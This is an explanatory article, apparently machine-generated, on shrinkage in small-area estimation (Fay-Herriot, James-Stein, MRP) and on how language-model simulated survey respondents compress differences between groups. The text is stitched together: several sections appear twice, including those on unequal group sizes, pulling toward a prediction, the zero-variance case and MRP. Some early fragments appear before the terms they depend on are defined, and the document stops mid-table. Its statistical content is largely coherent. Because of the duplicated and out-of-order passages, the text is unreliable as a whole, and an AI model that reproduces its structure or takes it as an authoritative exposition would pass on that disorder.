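# Shrinkage in small-area estimation and the compression of group differences in language model survey answers

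## What are small-area estimates and simulated survey respondents?

Small-area estimation is the branch of survey statistics that produces figures for groups with too few respondents for their own data to give a reliable answer. These groups are often counties or school districts, but despite the name they need not be places. Datta and Ghosh (2012), in *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation*, also count combinations of age, sex and other characteristics as small areas. Simulated survey respondents are a much newer method. A researcher describes a person to a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude), asks it a survey question, and records the reply as if that person had answered.

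Both methods are used to estimate a figure for every country, county or market segment when many of them have few or no respondents. Small-area estimators pull each group's figure toward an average, which lowers the error but makes the groups look more alike than they are. Language models seem to have a similar side effect, since their figures for different countries are often closer together than the survey figures. If the two effects have the same cause, statisticians' tools for the first might also work on the second.

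### Direct estimates and sampling error

Datta and Ghosh explain that surveys run short of respondents in small groups because designers usually aim for a set accuracy at a high level, such as a state, and users then want county figures from the same interviews. Sometimes the law requires such figures. In the early 1990s the US Congress obliged the Secretary of Commerce to publish poverty estimates for states, counties, local jurisdictions and school districts at least every two years. Subdividing people by their characteristics also leaves few respondents in each group, which Simmons and Hare (2023), in *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models*, call the sparse cell problem. Two sexes, six age bands, four levels of education and fifty states make 2,400 cells, so a poll of 1,000 people leaves most of them empty.

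A direct estimate is a group's figure computed only from that group's own respondents. In the simplest case it is their average answer. Most surveys use a weighted average, in which each respondent counts for the number of people he or she represents. Molina (2024), in *Frontiers in Small Area Estimation Research*, a review for the World Bank, treats direct estimates as the benchmark for every other method, since they rest on no assumption about how groups resemble one another and behave well when the group's sample is large. When it is small, any one sample can land far from the truth. That gap, which exists only because the survey reached some of the people and not all of them, is sampling error. For a simple random sample of n people from a group of N, its variance is

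sampling variance = (1 − n/N) × σ² / n,

where σ² is the variance of individual answers in the group. The first factor is close to 1 when the sample is a tiny part of the group. For a yes/no question on which a share p of people say yes, σ² is p(1 − p), and the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n.

With 39 respondents and a share near 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/39), or about 8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval then runs from roughly 34% to 66%. Comparisons between groups are less precise because both estimates have error, so the difference between two such groups has a standard error of about 11 points. If the real gap were 15 points, almost one survey in five would show it reversed or more than doubled. Halving the standard error requires four times as many interviews, or 156 per group.

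The survey estimates the average over all groups, the grand mean, much more precisely than the average for any one group. Thirty groups of 39 make 1,170 respondents, enough to bring the standard error of the grand mean down to about 1.5 points. Small-area methods use this precision by combining each group's direct estimate with information from all the groups. They give the group's own data a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on how reliable those data are.

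Very small samples can produce absurd estimates. The Colombian household data in *Small Area Estimation of General Indicators in Off-Census Years* (2025) include only two respondents from the indigenous population of Huila and three from that of Antioquia. The direct estimate of the poverty rate was zero for both populations. A second survey, with 40 times as many respondents from the first population and 29 times as many from the second, led to nonzero and much more plausible rates. The formula above would not reveal the problem, because an estimated share of zero gives a standard error of zero, which makes the worst estimate in the set look like the most precise.

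The sample size below which a group counts as small is partly a matter of convention. Pew Research Center adds error bars to some of its graphics when a subgroup's effective sample size (the number of interviews, reduced to account for precision lost to weighting) falls below 100. At that size, the standard error of a share near 50% is 5 percentage points. Rao and Rao (2026), in *Inferential Issues in Model-based Small Area Estimation*, set no numerical cutoff and call an area small when its sample cannot give a direct estimate of adequate precision. If a group has no respondents, a direct estimate is impossible, and any figure for the group has to come from another source.

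### How researchers simulate respondents

The idea of filling the gap with a computer model of the public is older than language models. Simmons and Hare recall the "People Machine" of the 1960 US presidential campaign, which pooled polling data into 480 types of voter and simulated how each would react if John F. Kennedy changed his position on, for instance, civil rights. The current practice, often called silicon sampling, goes back to *Out of One, Many* (2022), in which Argyle, Busby and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3 the backstories of thousands of real participants in US surveys and generated one "silicon subject" for each.

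A typical study gives a language model a description of a person, asks it a survey question, and combines the answers across many such people. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, did this with the European Social Survey, which interviews probability samples of residents in 30 countries. Wang drew 685 real respondents from each country, the number available in the smallest national sample, and described each person in a paragraph of plain sentences covering 20 recorded characteristics, including country, sex, age, education, income bracket and political leaning. The prompt added one survey question, the answer scale and an instruction to reply with a single number. In one version the model answered as the person, and in another it predicted how such a person would respond. Wang averaged the replies within each country to get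 simulated country means for 42 questions, then compared them with the survey's own means.

Taking the profiles from a real survey makes the mix of simulated respondents as representative as the survey's. If the model generated the profiles too, the mix would be unrepresentative, because text on the internet does not represent a country's population. With real profiles, the model supplies only the answer given each profile. The aggregation step resembles poststratification, in which a statistician averages estimates for population cells, weighting each cell by its share of the population.

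Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, reviewed 75 preprints that used simulated respondents. They found that 66 put questions to the model in small portions, usually in a fresh session each time, and 17 asked for a large set of answers at once (eight did both). They then used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to create 30 simulated counterparts for each of 2,012 Singaporean respondents to the World Values Survey. Asking in small portions cost about $600, and asking for many answers at once cost about $300 with no loss of accuracy. At such prices there is no practical limit on the number of simulated people per group, and simulating a country where nobody has ever run the survey costs no more than simulating any other.

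Generating many simulated answers does not guarantee an accurate estimate. Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, split the expected squared error of a simulated mean into the random variation of the model's replies and the squared difference between the model's long-run average and the truth. Only the first shrinks as replies accumulate. In their example, 45% of people would say yes and the model says yes half the time. A nominal 95% confidence interval built from 100 generated answers contains the true 45% in 81.4% of repetitions. With 1,000 answers, it does so in only 10.9%, because the interval narrows around the model's 50%. A direct estimate from 39 people is noisy, but its standard error measures that noise. A simulated mean can have almost no noise, and its remaining error cannot be detected without some human answers to compare it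 with.

### Asking for the group's figure directly

A researcher can also ask the model directly for a group's figure, without simulating individual respondents. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked four models to estimate the average rating, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, that people in each of 90 societies would give to 150 scenarios, such as kissing or reading a newspaper in various settings. Other studies ask for the whole distribution of answers, for example that 30% of the group would choose option A and 70% option B.

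Hou and Wang classify such replies as aggregate predictions, separate from simulated respondents. To turn stated shares into individual records, the researcher must add a rule for drawing them, and shares stated question by question do not show which answers go together in one person. Some methods combine the two approaches. The 2026 study *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* uses the same personas in two ways. It either has each persona state a probability for every option and averages these, or has each persona pick one option and counts the picks.

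How researchers ask a model for a group's opinions affects how closely its answers match the group's. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, had models express the opinions of groups such as Democrats or Republicans in several ways and measured what fraction of the answers would have to move to another option to match the human distribution. For Anthropic's Opus model of the time, the fraction was 23% when it stated the percentages and 33% when it wrote out a string of 30 sample answers. For GPT-4, it was 55% when the researchers took the distribution from the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters, which is worse than spreading the answers evenly over all options (36%). These models are several generations old, and the sizes of the gaps may well have changed. Still, two studies of one model can disagree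 on how far apart it places the groups because one simulates people and the other asks for a mean.

### Variation between groups and within groups

To say what a method loses, one has to separate the differences between groups from the differences among people in the same group. The law of total variance does this exactly. Write Y for a person's answer and G for the group the person belongs to. Then

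Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | G]) + E[Var(Y | G)].

The first term on the right is the variance of the group means, with each group weighted by its share of the population. The second is the average variance of individual answers within the groups. There is no third term because deviations from a group's own mean average to zero in every group, so they cannot correlate with the differences between the means. The between-group spread is the square root of the first term. The within-group spread is the standard deviation of individual answers within one group.

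Suppose 30% of people in one group and 70% in another group of the same size say yes, with yes coded as 1 and no as 0. The grand mean is 0.50. Each group mean is 0.20 away from it, so the between-group variance is 0.20², or 0.04. The variance within each group is 0.30 × 0.70, or 0.21, which makes the total variance 0.25. So 84% of the variation is among people in the same group, even though a 40-point gap between groups is very large by the standards of opinion research.

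Hou and Wang use these same two groups to show how a simulation can go wrong unnoticed. Suppose the model generates 50% yes in both groups. The overall share is still correct at 50%, but the 40-point gap has disappeared. Between-group variance is now zero and within-group variance has risen to 0.25, while total variance remains 0.25. On a yes/no question, the overall share determines the total variance, so if the share is unchanged, any variance lost between groups is added within them. A researcher who checked both the overall mean and the overall variance would therefore miss the error.

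Variation within groups can also be lost, for a different reason. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) uses the law of total variance to split the variation in 462,000 World Values Survey records into differences between full respondent profiles and differences among people with the same profile. Because people with identical profiles still give different answers, a model that returns one fixed answer per profile cannot reproduce the full human variance, however well it chooses that answer. The shortfall can be large. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), two human respondents of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair of options 3.7 to 7.6% of the time, compared with 46 to 47% for two personas run on the model GPT-6-sol.

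### Spread ratio, pattern correlation and explained share

Studies of simulated respondents use different measures, which accounts for a good part of the apparent disagreement between them. Three measures cover most of the results they report.

The spread ratio, k, is the between-group spread of the estimates divided by that of the true or surveyed means. A value below 1 means compression. At k = 0.5, the estimated groups differ half as much as the real ones. The pattern correlation, r, is the correlation across groups between the estimated and the true or surveyed means on one question. Eriksson and colleagues compute both for each scenario and treat the size and pattern of cultural differences as separate questions, since a model can get one right and the other wrong. Wang similarly argues that silicon samples must put countries in the right order and also reproduce their levels.

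The explained share, written η² (eta-squared), is the between-group variance divided by the total variance. It runs from 0, where knowing the group doesn't help predict the answer, to 1, where the group determines the answer. In the two-group example above, it is 0.04/0.25, or 16%. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compares the explained share for people with the explained share for models.

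The measures can disagree. In an invented example, four countries of equal size have mean answers of 4, 5, 6 and 7 on a ten-point scale, and three sets of estimates are each wrong in a different way.

| Source of the figures | Country means | Within-group spread | k | r | Explained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human survey | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 2.5 | | | 17% |
| Gaps halved, answers varied | 4.75, 5.25, 5.75, 6.25 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 5% |
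| Gaps halved, answers nearly uniform | 4.75, 5.25, 5.75, 6.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 56% |
| Gaps right, order reversed | 7, 6, 5, 4 | 2.5 | 1 | −1 | 17% |

The reversed estimates have a perfect k, because k does not measure which countries are high. Both sets with halved gaps have a perfect r, because a correlation stays the same when all the differences shrink in proportion. The explained share is especially misleading because it also depends on how much answers vary within each country. The two middle rows have the same country means and differ only in this variation, yet one study would report that country matters far less in the model than among people (5% against 17%), and another that it matters more than three times as much. A high explained share is therefore no evidence that a model places the groups too far apart, and it can occur even when the gaps are strongly compressed. Researchers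 also can't calculate it if the model supplied only a mean for each group.

Sampling error also complicates k and r, because the benchmark is usually itself a set of direct estimates, which exaggerate how much groups differ. Suppose the true shares in a set of groups have a spread of 10 points and the survey has 39 respondents in each group, which gives each share a sampling error of about 8 points. The variances add (10² + 8² = 164), so the surveyed shares have a spread of about 12.8 points. A method that got every group exactly right would score only 0.78 on both k and r against this survey, and might look compressed because of the error in the benchmark. Eriksson and colleagues had a median of 54 ratings per society and scenario, so they needed to check for this. They split each society's respondents into two halves and took the covariance of the two sets of means. The noise in the two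 halves is unrelated, so only the real differences between societies contribute to the covariance. The correction changed their spread ratios by only a few hundredths.

A partially pooled estimate has a k below 1 because the statistician accepted some compression in exchange for a smaller error, and the amount of compression follows from known quantities. Nobody chose the compression in a language model's answers. The question is whether the two methods still lose between-group variance in the same way, and whether a researcher can recover it. Recovery depends largely on r. Stretching a model's estimates would help if the groups are in the right pattern but too close together. If the pattern is also wrong, stretching would enlarge the errors along with the differences.

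Each group then needs its own weight, A/(A + D), calculated with that group's D. In the next table, the between-group spread is still 8 points, and we assume a grand mean of 50% and a direct estimate of 65% for every group.

| Respondents | Standard error | Own-data weight | Pooled estimate | Typical error after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 | 0.20 | 53.1% | 7.1 |
| 39 | 8.0 | 0.50 | 57.5% | 5.7 |
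| 156 | 4.0 | 0.80 | 62.0% | 3.6 |
| 624 | 2.0 | 0.94 | 64.1% | 1.9 |

Groups with fewer respondents move further toward the average, so two equally unusual groups will look different if the survey reached many people in one and few in the other. Pooling tends to move the smallest groups from the most extreme values to near the middle. Unequal weights can also change the ranking. When Efron and Morris estimated rates of the infection toxoplasmosis in cities in El Salvador, their estimates ranked the worst-affected cities in a different order than the direct estimates did. k and r are still equal, and both are now the square root of the average weight.

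### Pulling toward a prediction

The grand mean is a crude target for shrinkage if we know anything else about the groups. Robert Fay and Roger Herriot faced this problem in 1979 when estimating income per person in small American places, about 15,000 of which had fewer than 500 people.

For 1992, the standard estimate of A was zero, so the model gave no weight to any state's own survey data. This is reasonable for Washington, DC, where the direct estimate had a standard error of 5.6 points, but hard to defend for California, where it was 1.4 points. For 1993, the same method gave California's own data a weight of 44%.

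To fix this, they multiply the likelihood, the function of A that the standard method maximises, by two factors. The first is zero at A = 0, which keeps the estimate of A positive. The second, A + D, corrects a bias in the estimated weights. This bias arises because 1 − w is a curved function of A, so even an unbiased estimate of A gives too strong a pull on average. Since D differs between states, each state gets its own estimate of A. For 1992, the resulting weight on a state's own data was about 28% for California, about 1% for Hawaii and 0.3% for Washington.

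In simulations with 15 areas, the standard method estimated A as zero 12.4% of the time, although its true value was 15.9. The new method gave more accurate weights, but the errors of the final estimates hardly changed. So the new method mainly helps by keeping the estimates from being pulled all the way to the average, which matters more to someone studying the differences between groups than to someone who only wants a low average error.

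### Multilevel regression and poststratification

Fay and Herriot's model starts from one summary figure per group. Opinion researchers usually have individual answers and want to use what they know about each respondent, which multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) lets them do. *Bounding MrP* (2026) describes MRP as the standard approach in political science for estimating opinion in states, regions and municipalities. Andrew Gelman and Thomas Little laid the groundwork for it in 1997. Park, Gelman and Bafumi extended it in 2004, using sex, race, age and education, plus each state's previous presidential vote, to estimate how states would vote.

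With many respondents per cell, they go to the cells' own averages.

The regression's form can also hide differences. *How Bayesian Analysis Cracked the Red-State, Blue-State Problem* (2014) reports that rich and poor voted much the same way in New York and California, while in Texas the rich were far more Republican than the poor. A model with one income effect for the whole country would average these patterns and show neither. The solution was a multilevel model that lets the effect of income vary by state and partially pools those effects across states.

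They guessed that the real correlations were about a third higher. That seems like a lot, because they reported an average reliability of 0.8 for one of the surveys, and the standard correction, which divides by the square root of the reliability, would add only 12%. But reliability fell as low as 0.3 on some questions. In the same post, Yair Ghitza ran MRP on the full data, with census figures for the population, to get a better benchmark, and found correlations about 40% higher. His benchmark came from the same kind of model as the estimates he compared with it, which may have favoured MRP.

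Lax and Phillips also reported how much MRP understates the differences between states. For a sample of 1,000, the "shrinkage" of the standard deviation between states was about 0.78, which I read as the ratio of the estimated spread to the actual spread.

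## Why do small-area estimators pull groups toward the average?

When a group's direct estimate is far above the grand mean, the group's true mean is probably high too, but part of the gap is probably due to chance in the sample. Small-area estimators pull the estimate toward the grand mean to remove that part while keeping the real difference. How far they should pull it depends on how much the groups' true means differ and how large the sampling errors are.

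### The two-level model

Write θ for a group's true mean and y for its direct estimate. Morris (1983), in *Parametric Empirical Bayes Inference*, reviewed a family of models with two levels. In the simplest of them, the true means vary around a common mean, and each direct estimate varies around its group's true mean:

θ ~ N(μ, A)

y given θ ~ N(θ, D)

N(μ, A) is a normal distribution whose mean μ is the grand mean and whose variance A is the square of the between-group spread. D is the sampling variance, the square of the standard error, and for now it is the same in every group. Datta and Ghosh point out that the group averages alone are not enough to separate A from D, because both contribute to the same scatter. Statisticians therefore estimate D from other information, such as the individual answers, and then treat it as known.

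Suppose a statistician keeps a fraction c of each group's distance from the grand mean, so that the estimate is μ + c(y − μ). This estimate can be wrong because it still contains a fraction c of the sampling error, and because it has lost a fraction 1 − c of the group's real distance from the mean. These two errors are unrelated, so their variances add:

expected squared error = c²D + (1 − c)²A.

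With c = 1 this is D, the error of the direct estimate. With c = 0 it is A, the error from giving every group the grand mean. The minimum lies in between, where the derivative is zero, which requires cD = (1 − c)A. The solution is the own-data weight:

w = A/(A + D),

and the pooled estimate is wy + (1 − w)μ. Its expected squared error is wD, which is always less than D. It also equals (1 − w)A, which is always less than A. Much of the literature writes B for 1 − w and calls it the shrinkage factor. Datta and Ghosh prove that no other estimator that is linear in the direct estimates, and right on average over all groups, has a smaller squared error. That result doesn't require normal distributions.

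Suppose A = D = 64, so that the true means have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points and each direct estimate has a standard error of 8 points, about what a sample of 39 respondents gives. Then w is one half, and if the grand mean is 50%, a group with a direct estimate of 65% gets a pooled estimate of 57.5%. Pooling reduces the typical error from 8 points to √32, or about 5.7.

### Why the pooled estimates are too close together

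Direct estimates vary between groups because the true means differ and because of sampling error, so their variance is A + D. This is larger than the variance of the true means. Pooling multiplies each group's distance from the mean by w, and hence the variance by w²:

variance of pooled estimates = w²(A + D) = wA.

This is smaller than A. The table shows the figures for the example.

| Figures for the groups | Spread | Typical error | k | r |
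|---|---|---|---|---|
| True means | 8.0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Direct estimates | 11.3 | 8.0 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Pooled estimates | 5.7 | 5.7 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Grand mean for every group | 0 | 8.0 | 0 | undefined |

The missing variance, A − wA, equals the expected squared error of the pooled estimates. This follows from the law of total variance, which says that the variance of the true means is the variance of their best predictions plus the average variance left around those predictions. In the example, the total is 64, with 32 from each part. The best predictions leave out any variation that can't be predicted from the data, so they vary less than the true means unless they are perfect.

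Pooling toward the grand mean also leaves r unchanged when all groups have the same D. It moves every group by the same proportion of its distance to the mean, so the groups keep their order and relative distances. The error falls only because the differences are better scaled.

For the best pooled estimate, k and r are equal. The spread ratio is √(wA)/√A = √w. The covariance of the direct estimates with the true means is A, so their correlation is A/√(A(A + D)), which is also √w, and pooling does not alter it. Hence

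k = r = √w.

The equality matters beyond this model. If a set of estimates has the right overall average, its mean squared error is

A(1 + k² − 2kr),

where A is the variance of the true means. For a given r, this is smallest at k = r, where it equals A(1 − r²). One can therefore check any set of estimates, whatever method produced it. If k is below r, moving the groups apart would reduce the error. If k is above r, moving them closer together would. The slope of a line fitted to the true means, with the estimates on the horizontal axis, is r/k. In the example it is 1 for the pooled estimates and one half for the direct estimates, so groups measured at 10 points above the mean are really 5 points above it on average. Independent noise in the benchmark lowers k and r by the same factor, so the comparison also works against a survey.

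A compressed set of estimates can therefore be as accurate as the data permit for each group and still understate the inequality between groups. Statisticians who need to measure that inequality can restore the spread, for instance by constrained Bayes estimation, but this increases the errors in the group estimates.

### Estimating the weight

In practice nobody knows μ or A. But the variance of the direct estimates is A + D, so a statistician who knows D can infer A from how widely they scatter. The statistician Charles Stein showed in 1956 that shrinking the estimates of three or more means toward a guessed value gives a lower total squared error, on average, than leaving them alone. The result holds whatever the true means are. James and Stein gave a specific estimator in 1961, and later versions replaced the guess with the average of the groups. For m groups, the usual estimate of the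 shrinkage factor is then

1 − w = (m − 3)D/S,

where S is the sum of the squared distances of the direct estimates from their average. If 30 groups have direct estimates with a spread of 11.3 points and D is 64, S is 29 × 128, or 3,712, and the formula gives 0.47. Each group keeps 53% of its distance from the average, close to the ideal half.

Stein justified the method only by its total error. In the 1970s, Efron and Morris gave the interpretation used here, empirical Bayes. It treats the true means as draws from a distribution whose width is estimated from the data for all groups. Morris argued that most of the benefit comes from adding this second level to the model, and less from exactly how the weight is estimated. The applications he reviewed include false alarms at New York fire alarm boxes and the weight law schools should give to admission test scores. In each one, the shrunken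 estimates predicted new data better than the traditional ones. Actuaries had used similar methods, called credibility, to set insurance rates since 1918.

The guarantee covers only the total over all groups, not each group individually. For a group whose true mean lies a distance u from the grand mean, the expected squared error of the pooled estimate is w²D + (1 − w)²u². With A = D = 64, this exceeds the direct estimate's 64 when u is more than 13.9 points, which is true of about one group in twelve. If a group's true mean is 20 points above the grand mean, its pooled estimate is on average 10 points too low, with a typical error of 10.8 points, compared with 8 for the direct estimate. Pooling therefore increases error most for the most unusual groups, which are often the ones a researcher wants to find.

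### Groups of different sizes

Morris notes that almost all applications involve unequal sampling variances and warns against using Stein's estimator for them. Each group then needs its own weight, A/(A + D), calculated from its own sampling variance, D. The next table keeps the between-group spread at 8 points and assumes a direct estimate of 65% for every group and a grand mean of 50%.

| Respondents | Standard error | Own-data weight | Pooled estimate | Typical error after pooling |
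|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 | 0.20 | 53.1% | 7.1 |
| 39 | 8.0 | 0.50 | 57.5% | 5.7 |
| 156 | 4.0 | 0.80 | 62.0% | 3.6 |
| 624 | 2.0 | 0.94 | 64.1% | 1.9 |

Groups with fewer respondents move further toward the average. Two groups that really are equally unusual will therefore look different if the survey reached many people in one and few in the other. The smallest groups tend to have the most extreme direct estimates, but their pooled estimates tend to be near the middle. Unequal weights can also change the ranking. Efron and Morris's shrinkage estimates of toxoplasmosis rates in cities in El Salvador ranked the worst-affected cities differently than the direct estimates did. With unequal weights, k and r are still equal, and both are now the square root of the average weight.

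### Pulling toward a prediction

The grand mean is a crude target when other information about the groups is available. In 1979, Robert Fay and Roger Herriot addressed this problem in estimating income per person for small American places, about 15,000 of which had fewer than 500 people. The government needed the figures each year to distribute revenue-sharing money, but the 1970 census had asked only a 20% sample about income. Fay and Herriot also had data on each place's housing values, tax returns and surrounding county's income, among other things. They used a regression to predict each place's income per person from these data, then pulled its direct estimate toward the prediction.

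In the model, x′β, the regression prediction for a group with characteristics x, takes the place of μ:

pooled estimate = wy + (1 − w)x′β.

A is now the variance of the true means around their predictions, so good predictors make it small. This lowers w, the weight on a group's own data, but the estimates become less compressed because the predictions differ between groups. Suppose the true means again have a variance of 64 and the predictors account for three quarters of it. Then A is 16, and with D = 64, w falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The variance of the pooled estimates is 48 from the predictions plus 0.2 × 16 from the groups' own data, or 51.2. Both k and r rise from 0.71 to 0.89, and the typical error falls from 5.7 to 3.6 points. A low w therefore doesn't imply strong compression when the predictors are good. Any figure that tracks the true means can serve as a predictor, including a language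 model's estimate for each group.

*Small Area Estimation* (Ghosh, 2019) checks three sets of estimates against census figures for the 1979 median income of four-person families in the 50 US states and the District of Columbia. The sample estimates were off by $1,090 on average, and the Census Bureau's regression estimates by $723. Pooled estimates, which combined the sample figures with a regression that had one more predictor, were off by $451.

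### When the estimated variance is zero

The estimate of A can be badly wrong when there are few groups. The usual method subtracts the known sampling variance, D, from the observed variance of the direct estimates around their predictions. If the observed variance happens to be no larger than D, the estimate of A is zero. Each group's own data then gets no weight, and its estimate is the regression prediction or, without predictors, the grand mean. When the true A equals D and there are no predictors, this happens about 1% of the time with 30 groups and 12% with 10.

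*A New Model Variance Estimator for an Area Level Small Area Model* (Hirose and Lahiri, 2017) describes a case from the US Census Bureau's data on child poverty by state. For 1992, the standard estimate of the model variance A was zero, so the model gave no weight to any state's own survey data. This is reasonable for Washington, DC, where the direct estimate had a standard error of 5.6 points, but hard to defend for California, where the standard error was 1.4 points. For the following year, the same method gave California's own data a weight of 44%.

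To fix this, they multiply the likelihood, the function of A that the standard method maximises, by two factors. The first is zero at A = 0, which keeps the estimate positive. The second, A + D, corrects a bias in the estimated weights. This bias arises because 1 − w is a curved function of A, so even an unbiased estimate of A gives too strong a pull on average. Since D differs between states, each state gets its own estimate of A. With these estimates, California's own data received a weight of about 28% for 1992, Hawaii's about 1% and Washington's 0.3%.

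In simulations with 15 areas, the standard method estimated A as zero 12.4% of the time, although its true value was 15.9. The new method gave more accurate weights, but the errors of the final estimates hardly changed. It mainly prevents the estimates from collapsing completely to the average, which matters more for studying differences between groups than for achieving a low average error.

### Multilevel regression and poststratification

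Fay and Herriot's model starts from one summary figure per group. Opinion researchers usually have individual answers and want to use what they know about each respondent, which multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) lets them do. *Bounding MrP* (2026) describes MRP as the standard approach in political science for estimating opinion in states, regions and municipalities. Andrew Gelman and Thomas Little developed the basis for it in 1997. Park, Gelman and Bafumi extended it in 2004, using sex, race, age, education and each state's previous presidential vote to estimate the presidential vote by state.

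Buttice and Highton (2013), in *How Does Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Perform with Conventional National Surveys?*, set out the method in two steps. The researcher begins with a regression for the probability that a person says yes. In a typical application it has the form

Pr(yes) = logit⁻¹(β₀ + α_sex + α_race + α_age + α_education + α_state),

where logit⁻¹ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1 and each α is an adjustment for the person's category. The state adjustments have their own model:

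α_state ~ N(α_region + βz, σ²),

where z is a characteristic of the state, such as its presidential vote. The variance σ² has the same role as A in Fay and Herriot's model. A state with few respondents gets an adjustment close to what its region and z predict, and a state with many can depart from that.

The fitted regression gives a probability for every type of person in every state, including types the survey never reached. The researcher then averages these probabilities within each state, weighting each type by its number in the census. For yes/no questions, *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) gives the formula of Park and colleagues as

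state estimate = Σ N_j p_j / Σ N_j,

where N_j is the number of people in cell j and p_j is the predicted share who say yes. A poll with 2,400 cells and 1,000 respondents is no obstacle, since the regression fills the empty cells. The census must show how many people have each combination of characteristics, however, and separate totals for age and education are not enough.

MRP estimates can differ between states because their populations differ in composition, because z and region predict a difference, or because a state's respondents gave unusual answers. Partial pooling mainly shrinks the last kind of difference. *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2020) explains that with no predictors and very few respondents per cell, the estimates approach the overall sample mean. As the number of respondents per cell grows, the estimates move toward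 the cells' own averages.

The regression's form can also hide differences. *How Bayesian Analysis Cracked the Red-State, Blue-State Problem* (2014) reports that rich and poor voted much the same way in New York and California, while in Texas the rich were far more Republican. A model with one income effect for the whole country would average these patterns and show neither. A multilevel model solved this by letting the effect of income vary by state.

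### How well MRP recovers differences between areas

Early tests of MRP were encouraging but covered only a few questions, including same-sex marriage. Buttice and Highton tested it on 89 policy questions, each answered by at least 25,000 people in large US surveys. They treated the state averages in the full data as the truth, drew 200 samples of 1,500 people for each question, and ran MRP on every sample. In a national sample of that size, only California and Texas are expected to have more than 100 respondents each, and half the states are expected to have fewer than 20 each.

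The average pattern correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.91 across questions, with a median of 0.56, and was below 0.5 for 33 of the 89 questions. MRP did much better on abortion, gay rights and stem cell research, where the correlation averaged 0.81, against 0.51 for the rest. On these questions the state-level predictors, presidential vote and the share of religious conservatives, explained 63% of the variation between states, compared with 31% on the others. States also differed more on these questions, but differences between states still accounted for only 2.4% of the total variation in opinion, against 0.9% on the others, and the rest was disagreement within states.

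Strong state-level predictors and large differences between states tend to occur together, so Buttice and Highton varied them separately in simulations. With weak predictors and small differences, r averaged 0.17. Larger differences alone raised it to 0.61, strong predictors alone to 0.66, and both together to 0.87. On the real questions, how well age, education and the other individual characteristics predicted opinion made little difference. The importance of state-level predictors fits the algebra above, since they add information about which states are high, which pooling toward an average does not.

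Increasing the sample from 1,500 to 3,000 respondents hardly helped, but increasing it to 10,000 raised the average correlation from 0.58 to 0.75. These results don't justify going back to direct estimates, which tended to be even worse on the questions where MRP did badly. In practice, though, a researcher with one ordinary survey cannot tell how strong the state-level predictors are, and so cannot tell whether the estimates are good.

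Other MRP researchers welcomed the call for care but thought the correlations were too low. In *Mister P* (2013), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, Jeff Lax and Justin Phillips objected that the "true" state averages were themselves noisy, and guessed that the real correlations were about a third higher. That increase seems large for one of the surveys, where they reported an average reliability of 0.8. The standard correction divides by the square root of the reliability, which would add only 12%. But reliability was as low as 0.3 on some questions. In the same post, Yair Ghitza ran MRP on the full data to get a better benchmark, used census figures for the population, and found correlations about 40% higher. The comparison may have favoured MRP, because his benchmark came from the same kind of model as the estimates he was testing.

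Lax and Phillips also reported how much MRP understates the differences between states. For a sample of 1,000, they put the "shrinkage" of the standard deviation between states at about 0.78. If this is the spread ratio, as seems likely, the estimates vary between states about four fifths as much as the true values do. They expected a correlation of around 0.6 before correcting for noise. Raising that by a third gives 0.8, which would be close to the k of 0.78, but they did not say whether they had also corrected the spread for noise.

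British elections offer a harder test, with real results in 632 constituencies. *2024 general election MRP model post-mortem* (Hanretty, 2024) examines why the pollster Survation forecast 470 seats for Labour, which won 411. The model overestimated some parties where they were weak and underestimated them where they were strong. Hanretty calls this attenuation and considers it a particular problem with MRP. But Labour's figures were too high on average at every level of support, and he tentatively concluded that the forecast failed because its national vote shares were wrong, with Labour six points too high. When he reweighted the respondents to match the true national shares and reran the model, the attenuation disappeared for the three largest parties. It remained for the Greens and Reform UK, which he attributed to the difficulty of identifying the seats where they were competitive. Reform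 in particular had no past results that could be used as a predictor.

Hanretty's graphs have the forecast on the horizontal axis, so they test whether r/k is 1. The best pooled estimates pass that test even though they vary less than the results do. For the large parties, the reweighted model reduced the differences between constituencies about as much as its information warranted. This is compatible with a k below 1. Even the original forecast had a typical error of 5.6 points per party and seat, compared with 7.6 for adding the same national change to every constituency's previous result.

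Some pollsters now correct the spread of their constituency estimates. YouGov (2024) uses an "unwinding" algorithm that adjusts constituency vote shares to match the spread seen in past elections. Focaldata reported that its own version changed its Conservative forecast by around 40 seats.

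## How far do language models understate differences between countries?

Researchers have to measure the compression in a language model's answers by asking it about many countries and comparing its answers with a survey, because there is no formula for the amount as there is for small-area estimators. When Eriksson and colleagues did this for everyday norms in 90 societies, the differences between societies in the answers of four large commercial models were less than half as large as in the survey. The models were also often wrong about which societies were more permissive.

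### Everyday norms in 90 societies

The human ratings came from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, in which 25,422 people judged 15 kinds of behaviour, such as eating, arguing and flirting, in each of 10 situations. The researchers asked each model five times for a society's average rating of each scenario, on a scale from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate), and averaged the replies.

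They began with GPT-5, released in August 2025, without a fixed hypothesis, and found that its estimates differed too little between societies. On 13 April 2026 they therefore registered the prediction that k would also be below 1 in three models they had not yet queried: GPT-5.4 (March 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (both February 2026). The prediction held for all three.

| Model | k | k, corrected for survey noise | r | r, corrected for survey and reply noise |
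|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
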